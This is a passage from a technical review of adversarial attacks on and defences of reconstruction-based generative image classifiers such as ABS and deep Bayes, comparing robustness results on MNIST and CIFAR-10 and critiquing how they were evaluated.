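Several of these methods need no gradients. The boundary attack uses only labels, and two simple baselines add Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise. Transfer attacks use ordinary gradients to compute a change on a substitute network, then scale it up until the target classifier also fails. The researchers also ran PGD and other gradient attacks on ABS, estimating the gradients numerically, one pixel at a time and with several step sizes. Each gradient estimate takes at least 785 classifications, which means evaluating more than 60 million candidate codes.

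They designed two further attacks for the paper. The Pointwise attack looks for L0 changes:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise to the image until the classifier mislabels it.
2. Go through the changed pixels and restore each one to its original value if the image stays mislabeled without it.
3. Repeat until no pixel can go back.

The result depends on the initial noise, so the researchers ran the attack ten times per image.

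Latent Descent exploits the structure of ABS. At each step it finds the most likely wrong class, takes the copy that this class's decoder produces, and blends 1% of that copy into the image. Once the label flips, a binary search locates the flipping point more precisely, and a second search reduces the change by moving back toward the original image. Under this attack, with the L2 limit, ABS still classified 85% of images correctly and Binary ABS 97%. Both figures are higher than under the best general-purpose attacks, so the attack designed for ABS was not the strongest.

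### Results

The table gives the median adversarial distance for each model and, in parentheses, its accuracy within a fixed limit. The adversarially trained network is the one Mądry and colleagues released. The Binary CNN is an ordinary network that rounds its inputs during both training and testing. The nearest-neighbor classifier gives an image the label of the closest training image.

| Model | Clean accuracy | L2 (limit 1.5) | L-infinity (limit 0.3) | L0 (limit 12 pixels) |
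|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 99.1% | 1.1 (8%) | 0.08 (0%) | 9 (19%) |
| Binary CNN | 98.5% | 0.9 (3%) | 0.34 (64%) | 11 (38%) |
| Nearest neighbor | 96.9% | 1.5 (53%) | 0.19 (22%) | 10 (34%) |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 1.4 (35%) | 0.34 (88%) | 4 (0%) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 (80%) | 0.23 (8%) | 22 (78%) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 (39%) | 0.44 (77%) | 36 (82%) |

Plain ABS does best under L2 by a wide margin. The nearest-neighbor classifier also compares distances in pixel space, and its safe radius is exactly half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong and right training images. ABS in effect replaces the stored digits with all the digits that its decoders can generate, which improves the clean accuracy from 96.9% to 99.0% and the median L2 distance from 1.5 to 2.3. Many of the images that fool ABS look like something between two digits.

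The result for the adversarially trained network depends heavily on the boundary attack. Under the L2 limit, the network kept 88% accuracy against PGD with exact gradients but only 37% against the boundary attack. According to Schott and colleagues, the network's designers reported a median L2 distance above 5, compared with the 1.4 measured here. The network is still somewhat more robust than a plain CNN under L2. In their preprint's abstract, Schott and colleagues called it "highly susceptible" to both L2 and L0 changes, but in the abstract published in 2019 they wrote that it is less robust than undefended networks only for L0.

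### Why plain ABS fails under L-infinity

Plain ABS keeps only 8% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.3, no better than a plain CNN under the L2 limit, because its score adds up squared errors over the whole image and an L-infinity attacker may change every pixel. If all 784 pixels change by 0.3, the L2 size of the change is 0.3 × 28, or 8.4, more than three times the median L2 distance of ABS. Resistance to every L2 change below 2.3 guarantees resistance only to L-infinity changes below 2.3/28, or about 0.08.

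The measured median of 0.23 is better than that, because brightening pixels at random does little to make a 3 look like an 8. An attacker gains most by adding faint ink where an 8 has it and a 3 does not. Changing each of 100 pixels by 0.23 gives an L2 size of 2.3, so the two medians are consistent with attacks that mainly change about an eighth of the image.

Rounding removes this faint ink before the search begins. Accuracy at 0.3 rises from 8% for ABS to 77% for Binary ABS, whose median distance is 0.44. The median is below 0.5 because some pixels at the edges of strokes are gray, and a smaller change can push those across the threshold.

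Binary ABS is less robust than ABS under the L2 norm because an attacker only has to raise a black pixel to 0.5 for rounding to turn it white. Changing four pixels this way gives a change of L2 size 1.0, which rounding increases to 2.0 before the search begins. To exploit this, Schott and colleagues moved every altered pixel in a successful attack to either its original value or exactly 0.5. The median L2 distance drops from 2.3 for ABS to 1.3 for Binary ABS, so no single version of the classifier is robust under all three norms.

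### The dispute over 0.3

The adversarially trained network has higher accuracy than Binary ABS at the usual L-infinity limit of 0.3, 88% to 77%, but Binary ABS has the larger median adversarial distance, 0.44 to 0.34. Schott and colleagues regard the accuracy gap as an artifact of the threshold, because the adversarially trained network was trained against attacks of exactly that size. They note that a limit of 0.35 would strongly favor Binary ABS.

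The median doesn't require choosing a limit, and the other network's accuracy does drop sharply just past 0.3. But 0.3 was the standard limit before either model was finalized, and choosing 0.35 after looking at the curves would be no more neutral. Rounding also accounts for most of Binary ABS's robustness, since the Binary CNN reaches a median of 0.34 and 64% accuracy at 0.3 with no other defense. The ten VAEs add 0.10 to that median and 13 points to that accuracy.

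With a larger limit, the original label may also no longer be correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested this by trying to change the digit people saw in an image. For each test image, a program found the closest training image of another digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the test image toward it within the limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the images, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded on 21% of images at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. The hand-made changes succeeded on 88% at 0.4.

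On images whose label people had changed, the classifiers mostly failed to follow them:

| Share of images on which the model gives people's new label | Undefended network | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity changes up to 0.3 | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| L-infinity changes up to 0.4 | 51% | 18% | 8% |
| L0 changes | 80% | 58% | 47% |

Binary ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at a limit of 0.4. Part of that score comes from images on which the classifier kept a label that people would have changed. The percentages are imprecise because they are based on few images, about twenty for the automatic attack at 0.3. But they still undermine the case for treating a median of 0.44 as plainly better than one of 0.34.

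The L0 result should be read with the same caution. The program's successful L0 changes had a median size of 25 pixels, but on half of the test images, no L0 attack of up to 36 pixels succeeded against Binary ABS. Either the attacks missed smaller changes that cause errors, or Binary ABS keeps its label in some cases where a person would change it.

### How far to trust the numbers

All the ABS results come from attacks without exact gradients. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give their model an unfair advantage, and their measurements on other networks suggest how large it could be. On the plain CNN with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, PGD with exact gradients reduced accuracy to 0%, but PGD with estimated gradients left it at 37%. Under L2 the figures were 13% and 37%. For the Binary CNN, where a standard trick passes gradients through the rounding step, they were 11% and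 50%.

Estimated gradients did not weaken every attack this much. DeepFool, which repeatedly steps toward the nearest class boundary as if it were flat, cut the plain CNN to 0% accuracy under L-infinity with either type of gradient. PGD with estimated gradients also cut plain ABS to 13% under L-infinity, so the search does not make such gradients useless. Under L2, three different attacks on ABS gave similar medians of 2.4 (DeepFool with estimated gradients), 2.6 (the boundary attack) and 2.7 (Latent Descent). This agreement is mild evidence that the true median is not far below 2.3, though the evidence would be stronger if one of the three attacks had used exact gradients.

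For plain ABS, exact gradients should in fact be cheap. Schott and colleagues write that the structure of the model prevents their computation, since a label comes out of a search and not a single pass through a network. But the score is a maximum over codes, and Danskin's theorem gives the derivative of a maximum. It is the derivative of the expression inside, with the best code held fixed. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, invoke the same theorem to justify adversarial training. Applied to ABS, it gives

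gradient of (ℓ_c − ℓ_y) = ( G_c(z_c) − G_y(z_y) ) / σ²

where z_c and z_y are the best codes that the search found for the wrong and the right class. The attacker should add ink wherever the wrong copy is brighter than the right one and remove it wherever it is darker. This takes one classification per step instead of 785.

Latent Descent comes close to this, but it moves the image toward the wrong copy and ignores the right one. The two directions are nearly the same when the right copy is almost identical to the image, and diverge as that copy gets worse. The formula is exact only if the search has found the best codes, and the gradient can jump when a different code becomes the best one. Binary ABS would also need an approximation for rounding. No published test of either model appears to have used this gradient.

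### Later evidence

The trained ABS model is public. *Analysis by Synthesis* (Rauber, 2019), by one of the model's designers, provides a complete reimplementation and the raw data for the accuracy curves. Rauber believes the two versions are equivalent but does not guarantee it, and the published experiments used the original.

Most later papers that mention ABS quote its results without attacking it again. Maini and colleagues compared it with adversarial training against several norms at once. Their method, multi steepest descent, tries a step for each norm at every iteration of the attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most. They trained an ordinary four-layer CNN on the resulting images. In their main comparison, a classifier counts as correct on an image only if it still labels the image correctly under every attack in every norm.

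| Model | L-infinity | L2 | L1 or L0 | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% | 8% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 39% | 82% | 39% |
| Multi steepest descent | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

The two ABS rows repeat the 2018 figures, which were measured under different limits. ABS was tested with L2 changes up to 1.5 and L0 changes up to 12 pixels, and the new network with L2 changes up to 2.0 and L1 changes (the sum of the changes to all pixels) up to 10. The last figure in each ABS row is only an upper bound, taken from the single norm under which ABS did worst. The L-infinity limit was the same for both, and the new network was tested with larger L2 changes, so the comparison favors ABS, but the new network still does clearly better. So by 2019 a conventional CNN could keep most of its accuracy under all the norms, which neither version of ABS does. Its clean accuracy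 of 98.3% is slightly lower than theirs.

Maini and colleagues also repeated most attacks from ten random starting points and found that this made gradient-free attacks much more successful. They object that the ABS evaluation did not use restarts. The evaluation did run the Pointwise attack ten times, but the concern is fair for the other attacks.

The Pointwise attack has turned out to be weak for a different reason. It restores changed pixels one at a time, so it can stop at a set where every remaining change is necessary, even though a different, smaller set would also work. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an MNIST network trained against L2 attacks kept 73.0% accuracy against Pointwise when up to 15 pixels could change. Its accuracy was 34.0% against a version of PGD for L0 changes and 55.4% against CornerSearch, a new attack that needs no gradients. On a plain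 network, the three figures were 25.6%, 3.6% and 9.2%.

This weakness also affects comparisons that rely on the Pointwise attack. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) proposes a classifier that labels many copies of an image, each keeping only a random sample of the pixels, and takes a vote. Under the Pointwise attack, this classifier was considerably more robust than any model in the ABS paper, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Using the same attack made the results directly comparable. On an undefended CNN, the attack's median of 9 pixels is also close to the average of 8.5 for the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. But the attack performed poorly on the L2-trained network, which suggests that it can overestimate the robustness of a defended model more than that of an undefended one.

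The one later attack on ABS itself confirms that suspicion for L0. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a random search that uses only the classifier's scores. It sets a fixed number of random pixels to extreme values, then repeatedly swaps some of them for others, keeping a swap if it reduces the right class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search continues. On 100 test images with a limit of 12 pixels, it caused more errors in both ABS and Binary ABS than the Pointwise attack had, and Croce and colleagues concluded that the models are less robust than people had believed. They thought computing gradients through the classifiers' own search would take too much computation, so this test also leaves the exact-gradient question open.

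The accuracies of 78% and 82% under L0 are therefore too high. No one has published a break or an independent confirmation of the 80% under L2, the most impressive result for plain ABS. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke another VAE-based defense, the deep Bayes classifier, and left it as an exercise for the reader to check whether their attacks carry over to ABS. Wieland Brendel, who helped design ABS, co-authored that paper. The attacks do not carry over directly, because they targeted parts that ABS lacks at test time, such as a network that decodes the label from the code. But the strategy of finding the component that decides the label and attacking it with a simple objective would also apply to the difference between two copies.

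### Cost and color images

The search makes ABS slow to use as well as slow to attack. The work grows in proportion to the number of classes, so a classifier for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, would need a hundred times as many searches per image as the ten-digit classifier, even if eight numbers were enough to describe a photograph.

One variational autoencoder per class is probably not enough for images more complex than MNIST digits. In a preliminary experiment by Schott and colleagues, ABS labeled only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, well below what the best adversarially trained networks now achieve under attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that rounding restricts Binary ABS to grayscale images. Even a grayscale photograph would lose most of its detail if every pixel became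 black or white. To go beyond MNIST, Schott and colleagues suggested improved training and faster, better generative models, such as normalizing flows.

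## Deep Bayes classifiers and the attack that broke them

Deep Bayes is a family of classifiers from 2019 that, like ABS, use variational autoencoders to judge how well each class explains an image. They draw ten codes per class instead of searching through thousands, which makes them fast enough to try on color photographs. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma reported that deep Bayes resisted standard attacks better than comparable discriminative networks, and they added detectors for the attacks that got through. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues cut the best version's accuracy to below 5% and evaded its best detector. They also describe their failed attempts, which makes their paper a useful worked example of an adaptive attack.

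### Seven ways to connect image, code and label

Li and colleagues built seven classifiers by factoring the joint probability p(x, z, y) of an image x, a code z and a label y in different orders. A classifier is discriminative if some factor computes the label from the image, and generative if the model produces the image from the other variables.

Each name has three letters. The first is G for generative or D for discriminative. The second is F (fully connected) if image and label are linked directly, or B (bottleneck) if they are linked only through the code. The third is the variable that comes first in the product. The table also lists accuracy under PGD and the momentum iterative method, which is similar to PGD but carries part of each step over into the next.

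| Model | Joint probability | MNIST, limit 0.3: PGD / momentum | Airplane–frog, limit 0.05: PGD / momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z,y) | 7.7% / 9.0% | 67.7% / 58.1% |
| GFY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z,y) | 5.6% / 6.8% | 67.9% / 59.5% |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) | 32.5% / 5.6% | 83.9% / 71.5% |
| GBY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) | 9.0% / 1.5% | 67.3% / 56.5% |
| DFX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z,x) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
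| DFZ | p(z) p(x\|z) p(y\|z,x) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| DBX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z) | 6.0% / 19.7% | 4.2% / 6.1% |

In DFX and DBX, the factor p(x) is the same for every label and cancels, so their predictions don't depend on how plausible the image is. GFY has the same structure as ABS, in which the label helps determine the code and the two together determine the image. GBZ starts from a code and uses one decoder to turn it into an image and another to turn it into a label.

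### Scoring a class with ten codes

All the classes share one encoder, which takes the image and a candidate label c and outputs a Gaussian q(z|x,c) over codes. The classifier draws K codes from it and computes

score of c = log [ (1/K) Σ_k p(x, z_k, c) / q(z_k|x,c) ]

This method is called importance sampling. Dividing by q corrects for the encoder producing some codes more often than others, by giving those codes less weight each time they are drawn. The average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate of p(x, c), but it varies from one set of draws to the next, and Li and colleagues used only ten codes.

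For GBZ, the logarithm of a single ratio has four terms:

log p(x|z) + log p(c|z) + log p(z) − log q(z|x,c)

The first measures how well the code reconstructs the image, and the second is the log-probability that the label decoder gives to class c. The other two compare how probable the code is under the prior with how likely the encoder was to propose it.

### Three detectors

The scores are log-probabilities of image and label together, so Li and colleagues also used them to reject suspicious images. They proposed three tests:

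- Marginal detection rejects an image if −log p(x), computed by adding up the probabilities for all classes, is unusually high.
- Logit detection rejects it if −log p(x, y) is unusually high for the predicted label y.
- KL detection compares the classifier's output probabilities with the average output for training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is too large.

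Li and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector rejected 5% of clean training images.

KL detection works with any classifier, generative or not, and mainly catches low-confidence predictions. Suppose there are two classes and the average output for the predicted class is (0.99, 0.01). An output of (0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of 0.46, while an overconfident output of (0.9999, 0.0001) has a divergence of only 0.04. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the class boundary, so its images produce low-confidence outputs, and KL detection caught about 90% of those that fooled GBZ on MNIST.

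### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, the case for generative classifiers is weaker than it looks from the PGD column. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the strongest attack, and at a limit of 0.3 it is 5.6% for GBZ and 6.0% for the discriminative DBX. Plain ABS kept 8% at the same limit, and adversarial training had already reached 89%. At a limit of 0.2, the generative models do better than DBX, with 23% to 38% under the stronger of the two attacks compared with 18%.

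The detectors made up for much of this on MNIST. The marginal detector caught 84% of the PGD images that fooled GBZ at 0.3, and the logit and KL detectors each caught 92%.

The second test used only the airplanes and frogs of CIFAR-10, because the pixel-level models GFZ and GFY labeled fewer than half of the clean images correctly on the full ten classes. On the two-class task, the generative models labeled 89% to 92% of clean images correctly, a few points below the discriminative ones. Li and colleagues then attacked the 1,577 images that every model had labeled correctly. Under the stronger attack, at a limit of 0.05, GBZ still labeled 71.5% of them correctly, compared with 4.2% for DBX. But the detectors did badly, with the marginal detector catching 13% of the successful PGD attacks on GBZ and the KL detector 40%. Li and colleagues blamed the squared pixel error, which models photographs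 poorly.

For all ten classes, Li and colleagues therefore took features from VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network with 93.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and fitted the latent-variable model to the feature vector Φ(x) instead of the pixels. Squared error between VGG features is a common measure of visual similarity and agrees fairly well with human judgments, so they hoped the combined model would detect when an image did not look like its predicted class.

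GBZ, using features from VGG16's ninth convolutional layer, classified about 92% of clean images correctly. Under PGD, its accuracy was 38.3% at a perturbation limit of 0.02 and 24.2% at 0.05, limits on either side of the usual 8/255. VGG16 alone scored 0.6% and 0%. With features from a later, fully connected layer, GBZ's accuracy at 0.02 fell to 6.1%, so its robustness depended heavily on which layer supplied the features. The KL detector caught 93% of successful attacks at 0.02, leaving only about 4% of the attacked images both misclassified and undetected.

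### The checks for gradient masking

Li and colleagues knew that gradient attacks can fail even when a classifier is not robust, so they also tried attacks that do not use the classifier's gradients. For two of these, they trained a substitute network to imitate the classifier, attacked the substitute, and tested the resulting images on the classifier. One substitute learned from the classifier's output probabilities on the training set, and the other learned only from labels obtained by querying the classifier. Another attack, SPSA, estimates each gradient from the classifier's scores using 2,000 samples.

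The two transfer attacks and SPSA all did worse than PGD with exact gradients. On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3, GBZ kept about 30% accuracy under PGD, 51% and 67% under the transfer attacks, and 79% under SPSA. If gradient masking had made the gradients useless, attacks that don't rely on the classifier's gradients should have reduced accuracy more than PGD did. Li and colleagues concluded that masking was an unlikely explanation for the robustness.

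Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that scored the classifier separately for each sampled code and added a penalty for triggering the detector. On MNIST at 0.2, scoring each code separately cut GBZ's accuracy from 57.4% to 35.5%, but the logit detector caught 91% of the successful attacks. A heavy penalty lowered the detection rate to 11.5% but raised accuracy to 90.5%. They took this trade-off as evidence that an attacker could not beat the classifier and the detector at once.

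### Building the attack

Tramèr and colleagues attacked GBZ, the classifier Li and colleagues had found most robust, paired with the KL detector, which had performed best. They started from the released code and used the standard L-infinity limits for both datasets. The code combines three networks, four terms per score, random sampling and a detection step, which standard attacks struggle to optimize together. Tramèr and colleagues guessed that one of the four terms might matter far more than the others, and that an attack on the classifier would need little adjustment to fool the detector too.

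Running PGD for longer and drawing more codes did not help. A cruder method, repeatedly adding random noise to an image and starting again, reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to below 50% after a few thousand tries.

The noise on the image barely mattered. The class scores varied so much between draws that the model mislabeled an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same clean image until the classifier made a mistake. At an error rate of 5% per try, 60 tries give a 95% chance of at least one error. Li and colleagues reported a clean error rate of only about 2.5% for this model on a single pass, and neither paper explains the difference. Drawing more codes would reduce the variation but make every classification slower.

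An attack on a classifier that errs by chance may succeed only through luck. Tramèr and colleagues wanted images that would fool the model on almost any random draw, so they compared the four terms of the score between the true class and the wrong ones. Only the label decoder's term, log p(c|z), differed much. The reconstruction error, which is supposed to make the classifier generative, was nearly the same for every class.

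They then ran ordinary PGD on that one term to lower the label decoder's log-probability for the true class. They averaged over 100 codes when computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original model, which used ten. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. The KL detector, which the attack was not designed to evade, caught only 20% of the successful adversarial images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

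On MNIST, the lower accuracy was not surprising, since the momentum attack had already reduced GBZ's accuracy to 5.6%. Detection changed more, as the KL detector had caught 92% of the momentum attack's successes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and the detection rate both changed substantially.

### Feature adversaries

To defeat the detector completely, Tramèr and colleagues first added the KL divergence to the attack's objective. This failed, and it was slow because every step needed the scores of all classes. They then tried a feature adversary, an attack described by Sabour and colleagues in 2016. The attacker picks a clean image from another class and changes the original until the outputs of an internal layer match those for the clean image. Matching the label decoder's outputs fooled both the CIFAR-10 classifier and the detector at once on 99% of images.

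A simpler version needs to know nothing about the generative model. The CIFAR-10 classifier sees an image only through its VGG features, so the attacker can choose a clean image x_t from another class and use PGD to find a nearby x′ that minimizes

L(x′) = ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖²

If the two feature vectors were identical, everything computed from them, including reconstruction errors, class scores, output probabilities and detection statistics, would have the same distribution for both images. The marginal and logit detectors would also fail, since they measure the likelihood of the features rather than the pixels. In practice the match was only approximate, but the attack succeeded every time. A better generative model on the same features would not have helped, because it would still have received the features of the wrong class.

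The technique also works on defenses without a generative model. Tramèr and colleagues used it against a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the class scores shift abnormally. Its designers had reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Matching the scores of a clean image cut the detection rate to at most 17%, and averaging over the noise during the attack cut it to zero.

Feature matching is much harder against adversarially trained networks, whose internal responses change less under small perturbations. A generative classifier on top of such a network might therefore resist feature matching, but much of the robustness would come from adversarial training.

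The MNIST version has no VGG network in front. Each attacked image fooled this version on about 90% of draws. Clean images also failed up to 10% of the time, so the attack's failures on the other 10% of draws could have been noise. To check this, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same encoder output always led to the same ten codes, which left clean accuracy unchanged. PGD on the label term, stopped as soon as an image also passed the detector, then succeeded on every image.

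### Why the earlier checks missed it

The checks for gradient masking compared attacks that had much the same objective. PGD followed exact gradients of the full score, SPSA estimated those gradients, and the substitute models imitated the classifier's outputs. PGD worked best, which shows that the exact gradients carried useful information. But none of the attacks tried a different objective, so the comparison could not show that attacking one term of the score was far more effective than attacking the full score.

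The detector-aware attack had a similar weakness. It had to cause misclassification while keeping a detection penalty low, and its failure to do both shows only that this particular sum of objectives was hard to optimize. Feature matching avoids the conflict because an image with the same internal features as a clean frog image also gets its label and detection statistics.

Several of the original results already suggested that the attacks were weak and gave reason to look for stronger ones. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed size limit, so it should eventually fool any classifier. Yet when Li and colleagues gave distance almost no weight, GBZ labeled 67% of the attacked MNIST digits correctly. At an L-infinity limit of 0.5, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reduced GBZ's accuracy to 27%, but an attacker could have reduced it to about 10% by turning every digit into the same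 gray square. The momentum method also lowered GBZ's accuracy far more than PGD did, perhaps because carrying over earlier steps averages out some of the noise from the random codes. GBZ's accuracy had also fallen when the attack took the random codes into account.

### What the break says about generative classification

GBZ is less generative than its name suggests. Its image decoder sees only the code and never the label, so Bayes' rule gives

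p(y|x) = ∫ p(z|x) p(y|z) dz

GBZ infers which codes could have produced the image and averages the label decoder's predictions over them. DBX uses the same formula but learns p(z|x) directly, while GBZ derives it from the image decoder. In both, a small discriminative network maps the code to a label, which explains why the reconstruction error hardly varied between classes. ABS and GFY have no such network, so they can label an image only by how well each class accounts for it.

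The CIFAR-10 result shows that a generative classifier is no safer than the features it receives, but it doesn't test one that works on pixels. Li and colleagues had warned in an appendix that an attacker might find a small change that brings an image close to the wrong class in feature space, which is what the feature adversary does.

Some of the original claims remain untested because Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the airplane–frog models or report how the marginal and logit detectors would perform on their MNIST images. They also stress that they do not consider the techniques behind the broken defenses worthless. Their attack removes the evidence that GBZ is robust, but it does not settle whether a classifier that relies on reconstruction would be robust.

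### A similar design in 2024

Four years after the attack, *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) again put a latent-variable classifier on top of VGG features. This model also receives the original image and has to account for both the image and the features. It extends deep CAMA, a classifier from *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020). Li also led the deep Bayes work. Deep CAMA separates the causes of an image into its label, a variable m for deliberate manipulation, and a code z for everything else. Zhao and colleagues trained on clean images with m set to zero and used an encoder to infer m at test time.

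The version with features from nine convolutional layers labeled 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Zhao and colleagues report that its accuracy under PGD was over 80% at a perturbation limit of 0.05 and 50% at 0.1, better than all their baselines. One of those baselines was GBZ on ninth-layer VGG features, which Tramèr and colleagues had already fooled on every image. Zhao and colleagues present this baseline as a robust classifier and don't cite the attack.

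The evaluation used FGSM, iterative FGSM, and PGD with 30 steps. It did not include feature matching, an attack on separate terms of the score, or gradient-free attacks. The size of the PGD changes is unclear. The paper gives the norm as L2, and for pixel values between 0 and 1, an L2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by less than half a brightness level. If that is the limit, the test was very mild. FGSM lowered the model's accuracy by less than 10 points even at the largest limit, 0.2, which would be suspicious if the limit applied to each pixel. Zhao and colleagues published a journal version in 2025 and retitled the preprint *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* that December.

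The 2020 attack might not work unchanged on the new model, which has no label decoder and takes both pixels and VGG features as input. An attacker who gives an airplane image the VGG features of a frog still leaves the airplane's pixels in the other input. But those pixels may have little effect on the label. In the same experiments, deep CAMA, which takes only pixels as input, stayed below 50% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so most of the new model's accuracy probably comes from the VGG features. An attack that matches those features while leaving the pixels nearly unchanged would show which input decides the label.

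## Attempts to extend reconstruction-based classifiers beyond MNIST

Deep Bayes relied on VGG features to classify photographs, and attackers could exploit those features. Other researchers stayed closer to ABS and labeled images by how well they could be reconstructed as a member of each class. Their first obstacle was accuracy on clean images, since ABS had labeled only 54% of them correctly on CIFAR-10. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), which compares image classifiers with human perception, left ABS out of its CIFAR-10 experiment for this reason and used a hybrid model instead. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) wrote that the robustness of generative classifiers on MNIST had still not appeared on more complex datasets such as CIFAR-10.

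### When the wrong class can draw the image too

An Ju and David Wagner designed E-ABS (2020) to extend ABS to harder images, and Ju pursued the problem in a Berkeley thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*. The thesis identifies a fault that Ju calls out-of-domain reconstruction: an overly powerful generator can produce images unlike any in its training data. This undermines a classifier that compares reconstructions, because a generator trained only on 3s may copy an 8 almost as well as the generator for 8s.

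Larger decoders can reduce ABS's estimated safe radius even as they improve its reconstructions. If we ignore the penalty on codes, the radius is half the difference between the input's distance to the nearest wrong-class reconstruction and its distance to the correct-class one. Distances of 6 and 4 therefore give a radius of 1. If larger decoders reduce these distances to 2 and 1, the radius falls to 0.5. If every decoder could copy any image perfectly, both distances would be zero and the reconstructions would carry no information about the label.

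Ordinary VAE training does little to stop a generator from reconstructing images of other classes well. Each generator is trained only on its own class, so its loss has no term for how well it reconstructs the others. The penalty on unusual latent codes helps if reconstructing an image from another class requires an unusual code. But the squared error is summed over 3,072 pixel values on CIFAR-10, compared with 784 on MNIST, so a small improvement per pixel can more easily outweigh the penalty.

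A weaker generator isn't a good solution either, because these classifiers compare images pixel by pixel. If a decoder reproduces a patch of one-pixel-wide black (0) and white (1) stripes but shifts them by one pixel, every pixel is wrong by 1. If it draws flat gray instead, every pixel is wrong by only 0.5, and the squared error is a quarter as large. To do better than gray, the decoder has to store the exact position of the stripes, which is irrelevant to whether the object is a zebra or a shirt. Photographs are full of such detail, and a decoder with enough capacity to reproduce it may also have enough to reproduce images of other classes.

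Ju's thesis addresses both problems. Ju extended generative classifiers from simple digits to structured color images by combining a method against out-of-domain reconstruction with other extensions. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ju analyzed out-of-domain reconstruction separately and proposed another method against it, along with a new similarity measure that significantly improved the classifiers. The last part of the thesis returns to discriminative networks through randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. Ju used these networks to model the distribution of images under noise and found that this made otherwise unprotected networks more robust.

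### One generator for all classes

Training a separate generator for every class becomes expensive as the number of classes grows. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), a precursor of ABS, had reached 97.81% clean accuracy on MNIST with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, instead trained one GAN that takes the class label as an input. Their classifier gives the image x the label c with the lowest value of

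L_c = min over z of [ ‖G(z, c) − x‖ − β log P(z) ]

where G(z, c) is the image generated from code z and label c, P(z) is the prior probability of the code, averaged on the log scale over its entries, and β is 0.5. One generator saves training, but the classifier still searches separately for each class. With ten random starts of 200 steps each, labeling a single image among ten classes takes 20,000 gradient steps, forty times as many as ABS uses.

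Alirezaei and Tasdizen argue that the classifier is robust by construction, because each class can generate only a limited range of images and so cannot come arbitrarily close to an adversarial example. Out-of-domain reconstruction undermines this assumption. In one of their experiments, removing the P(z) term, which restricts the codes, reduced clean accuracy on MNIST from 97.50% to 86.71%, probably because the wrong classes could then reconstruct the image from improbable codes.

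The classifier was tested on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale clothing images in the same format, with adversarial perturbations limited to an L-infinity norm of 0.3. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier papers.

| Attack | MNIST: inversion | MNIST: adversarial training | Fashion-MNIST: inversion | Fashion-MNIST: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | – | 84.5% | – |
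| Transfer, one step | 95.6% | 96.7% | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| White-box, one step | 86.4% | 94.9% | 41.8% | 73.9% |
| White-box PGD | 85.8% | 92.0% | 36.9% | 71.7% |

On clothing images, the classifier loses more than half of its accuracy under white-box attack and keeps about half as much accuracy as an adversarially trained model. Its good result under the transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the same model does far worse when the attacker uses its gradients.

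The MNIST result is harder to believe. Plain ABS also compares images by their squared pixel distance, and it kept only 8% accuracy at the same limit. Here PGD barely improved on a single step, which often means that an attack has stalled. The attack's objective may be to blame. It averages

max( 0, 1 − S_y + S_i )

over the wrong classes i, where y is the right class and S is the negative of the loss L. Once the right class leads every other class by more than 1, all these terms are zero and so is their gradient. With copies at distances 4 and 6 and equal code penalties, the lead is 2, and the attack has no direction to follow from the original image. If the program measures distance as the formula does, many MNIST digits may have survived for this reason. Fashion-MNIST has classes that look more alike, such as shirts and coats, so smaller leads would give the attack more to work with.

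This experiment is close to a test that has never been run on ABS. Alirezaei and Tasdizen could compute gradients despite the search for a code, because the image appears directly in the distance that the classifier minimizes. Repeating their attack with the simple difference S_i − S_y as the objective would show whether the MNIST figure holds.

### Searching for the label and the code together

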